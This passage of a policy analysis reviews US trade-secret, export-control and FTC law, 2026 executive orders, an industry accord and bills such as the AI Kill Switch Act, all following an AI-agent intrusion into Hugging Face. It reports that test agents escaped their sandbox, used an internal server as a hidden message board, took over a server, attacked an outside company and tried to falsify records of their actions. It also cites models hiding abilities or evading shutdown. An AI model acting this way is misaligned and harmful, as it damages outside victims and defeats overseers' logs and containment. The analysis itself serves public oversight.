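Trade secret law may reach further than the hacking laws in one respect. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can be liable for using a secret if it had "reason to know" that someone obtained it improperly. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known in time that its agents were copying Hugging Face's private code. But if OpenAI later trained a model on transcripts containing that code, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had used a stolen secret knowing where it came from. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained a model this way.

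These laws mostly apply once someone has suffered harm or has tried to cause it. No specific federal rule stops a developer from doing any of the following:

- running hacking tests without adequate isolation
- switching off a model's cyber safeguards for a test
- restarting tests after an escape without an outside check of the repairs
- keeping no record of the commands an agent ran
- publishing the weights of a model that can hack

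The FTC Act comes closest to covering the first item, because it applies to practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, not only those that already have. But the FTC would have trouble writing an order that courts would uphold. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. An order requiring "adequate isolation" could fail for the same reason, at least until there is an accepted standard for it.

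Federal rules for dangerous pathogens could be a model for rules on dangerous AI tests. A laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria must register with the federal government, admit inspectors and report any release immediately, even if nobody falls ill. The comparison is imperfect, because no escaped AI agent has killed anyone yet and AI agents have many more commercial uses than anthrax. But the pathogen rules show that Congress can regulate how people run risky experiments without banning the experiments or waiting for an accident.

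### The June order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

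Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump's staff dropped that draft about two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The arrangement is voluntary. The order also bars interpreting its section on models as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit. It does not address how developers should isolate a model during testing, or require anyone to report an escape or notify a victim.

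Even full participation would probably not have prevented the July intrusion. The framework didn't exist yet, because agencies had until about August 1 to design it. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and the unreleased research model that did most of the damage was still in testing. A developer can run its most dangerous experiments months before the government sees the model.

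The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't easily judge how it works. In August the White House shared the main points with a few technology companies, IAPP reports. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

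The order's instruction to give priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI also covers identity fraud and wire fraud.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. The withdrawal came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

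The Anthropic models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said the department acted because the models' hacking abilities were so advanced (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

The June order's clause on licensing only prevents agencies from treating that section of the order as a source of licensing power, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already given the Commerce Department the power to require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go to foreigners. A company that deliberately ignores such a requirement risks heavy fines, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison.

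The legal argument for using this power on a hosted model is weaker. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model in an American data centre, only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server does not by itself export the software. Anthropic might have had a reasonable case, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. The models were also back on sale after 19 days, which left little to dispute.

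Export controls are a poor tool for preventing escapes. They govern who receives a technology, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July from OpenAI's own machines. The government had persuaded OpenAI to limit who could use GPT-5.6, but it had no say over how OpenAI tested the same model internally. The controls also generally exclude technology that is freely available to the public. A company that sells access to a dangerous model may therefore be easier to stop than one that posts its weights publicly.

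The June action shows that the government can move very fast when it believes a statute allows it to. But there was no published rule, so a developer could not look up which abilities would lead to a withdrawal or what it had to do to get its model back.

### The September order and the industry accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order on "super intelligence" and published an accord with six AI companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) and Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) both describe the order as being about terminology. It gives companies no duties concerning containment or incidents.

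The accord is a two-page document signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. Companies should make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
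2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The first layer is the closest the federal government has come to getting a promise that models won't break into other people's computers. The fourth might have helped at OpenAI, where leaders missed the early warnings about the agents' message board, but a board committee that meets every few months meets too rarely to stop an attack that takes a weekend.

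Mascellino's account mentions no duty to tell a victim or the government about an intrusion. This is a serious omission, since all the reporting it describes is within the company or between the company and its auditor. A signatory could presumably have handled the Australian break-in as OpenAI did, by emailing a general inbox weeks later, and still have met its commitments.

The accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The six signatories do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models,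 or the testing contractor Irregular.

The accord may still have some legal effect. If a signatory falsely told the public that outside auditors had checked its controls, the FTC could call that deceptive. A case based on the accord itself would be harder to make, because the accord is about what companies "should" do.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back products, even for good reasons. According to Steptoe, a bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or jointly delay a high-risk model, provided they give written notice first.

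### The main bills

Some bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model, while others would set standards for organisations that use agents. Steptoe's summaries, Lieu's office and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* give the bills' main terms.

| Bill | Main duty | Who it covers | Agency | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Be able to slow or shut down a model; report incidents within 15 days | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue, for models that cost over $100 million in computing | Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
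| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety plan, pass yearly audits, report critical safety incidents | Developers of the most advanced models, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Commerce | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million in the most serious cases |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report listed activity within seven days | Models and developers that the Commerce Department designates | Commerce | None in Steptoe's summary |
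| Stop Rogue AI Act | Follow new standards for running agents | Federal civilian agencies and bidders for new contracts; voluntary for others | NIST and CISA | None reported |
| AI AGENT Act | Register agents that act for users; let users bring them to large platforms | Agent providers and large online platforms | FTC | None in Steptoe's summary |

House members had introduced the first three bills by August 3. Steptoe reported that day that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act had also been introduced. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, later announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios observed at the time that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

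#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to throttle a model, limit who can use it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how serious the threat is. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the company could ask for reconsideration.

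According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), the events that could lead to an order include at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model trying to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown, and other losses of control. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified only under the last category, since nobody died and the damage was much smaller.

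A shutdown order would have come too late, because nobody knew which company to send it to until July 20, and by then OpenAI was already stopping its tests. The bill's reporting duty could have been more useful if it had covered the earlier escapes. OpenAI's responders learned on June 27 that agents were using an internal server as a message board. If that had counted as a reportable incident, the bill's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, a day after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The seven-day deadline in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran also sponsors, would have fallen on July 4. But OpenAI didn't discover until July 4 that agents had taken over the server. If the reporting period had started then, the seven-day deadline would have been July 11 and the 15-day deadline July 19.

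A few days therefore matter a great deal. The definition of an incident does too, because one that required damage to an outsider would not have covered either discovery.

The bill would also require companies to preserve model weights and other technical records so that investigators could rerun a test. This might be its most useful provision, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem in time.

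The $20 million is the daily maximum for ignoring an emergency order, though some reports describe it as the maximum for any violation. At that rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's AI revenue for a company that only just met the revenue threshold. OpenAI could afford to keep paying for longer, but ignoring the order would hardly be worth the money.

A kill switch is poorly suited to models with published weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. If the final rule required a working shutdown for every covered model, large American companies might have to stop publishing weights.

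#### Standards and certification for agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that run agents. The standards would cover ways to verify what agents do, logs that nobody can alter and an up-to-date inventory of every agent. Gottheimer told Axios that companies should "know exactly who's behind" AI agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy.

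Reliable logs would help with a problem from the OpenAI case, where some agents tried to falsify records of their actions. An inventory would help a company notice that one of its agents was misbehaving. Common identification might eventually help banks recognise their customers' agents, but an intruder won't register itself. The standards would also be voluntary for most companies, and OpenAI would have had to follow them in July only if a federal contract required it.

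Axios describes Warner's bill as a way to vet the companies that sell AI agents. According to Steptoe's fuller summary of what is apparently the same bill, it would also require large online platforms to let people delegate some of their activities to an agent, and the FTC would recognise independent bodies to certify agents. If the bill had been law, Amazon might have had to admit an assistant like Perplexity's, provided it was certified. The bill would do little about a model that escapes from a test, because it is not acting for a user.

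#### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the most comprehensive of these bills. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and license private organisations to assess the biggest developers at least every six months. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use for 45 days, and for 90 more after a written finding.

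The power over internal use is important because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal test. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the research model. But the bill shares terms with California's SB 53, including "critical safety incidents" and "catastrophic risk". If it also adopts California's definitions, it will leave the same gap for break-ins that copy files without hurting anyone.

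In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a different bipartisan bill. According to IAPP, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely prompted the negotiations. These people thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", but no text was public at that point, so the bill's thresholds and penalties can't be compared with those of the other bills.

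Congress enacted no new law before the elections. The talks mattered because Thune leads the Republican majority and Cruz chairs the committee that handles most technology bills. Both will lose those positions when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

### Whether new rules are worth the cost

Hacking is already illegal whatever tool the hacker uses, so a special law for agents would add little against attackers. Opponents of new rules can make this argument, but it is much weaker for tests of agents, because little existing law applies before something goes wrong.

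Regulation also has costs, and the June order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Axios reports that American officials at a G20 meeting urged other governments to avoid AI rules that could reduce profits or change how products work because of security concerns. A rule that delayed every new model by several months could be expensive, but the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act limit its burden to very large companies, and a better sandbox costs little compared with the $100 million in computing that a covered model requires.

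OpenAI has lobbied for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in September that the company also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP. This support weakens the claim that rules would cripple the industry but does not refute it, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a small competitor and may prefer one predictable federal law to lawsuits in several states.

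A government could also misuse the power to shut down models. After the June restrictions affected access to some American models overseas, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch", according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A law with that name would make the diplomats' job harder. A hospital in Germany might reasonably choose a downloadable Chinese model that no one can switch off. But the government has already shown with Anthropic that it can take a model away. A statute that defines the grounds for an order and lets a company object seems safer than relying on unpublished criteria.

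The best argument for binding rules is that when an AI system escapes, its developer doesn't pay most of the costs. Hugging Face had to investigate the July intrusion and replace its credentials, and it would struggle to recover those costs in court. A company under pressure to release a model therefore has too little reason to delay a test.

Supporters of voluntary measures also have some good evidence. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily searched its old test records, but it began only after OpenAI's admission, when the earliest known intrusion was already about six months old. The incidents involved several developers and a government institute, so it is hard to blame one careless company.

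A narrow law might avoid much of the cost. Congress could require developers to isolate hacking tests, keep complete logs, and report any escape within a few days, even if it harmed no one. Agencies could start from the October guidance, which already covers most of this. Turning that advice into rules a court can enforce would still take substantial work.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

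Congress has passed no law on AI agents, but the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against varying state laws, which the White House calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." He directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

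An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law, but only if it comes from Congress or from an agency using power Congress gave it. Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

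The Justice Department could argue that a law like SB 53 burdens interstate trade too heavily. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge to the requirement to publish safety plans might be more likely to succeed, but it would not clearly extend to the requirement to file confidential incident reports.

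States have continued to legislate. IAPP reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors a year later.

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some of this. According to Steptoe, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks. It is unclear from Steptoe's summary whether the word "new" would exempt SB 53, which is already in force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because it relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. Warner's bill would override only state laws that conflict with it.

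There is a sensible case for a single federal rule because, from January, developers will face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. A company dealing with an emergency should not need separate legal advice for each state to decide whom to notify first.

The FRONTIER Act could create a gap in reporting requirements because, like CIRCIA, it depends on regulations that an agency would have to write. If state reporting laws stopped applying the day Trump signed the bill and the federal rules took as long as CIRCIA's, developers could go nearly five years with no duty to report to anyone. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect. It could also let states set stricter requirements than the federal law, as it did with medical privacy.
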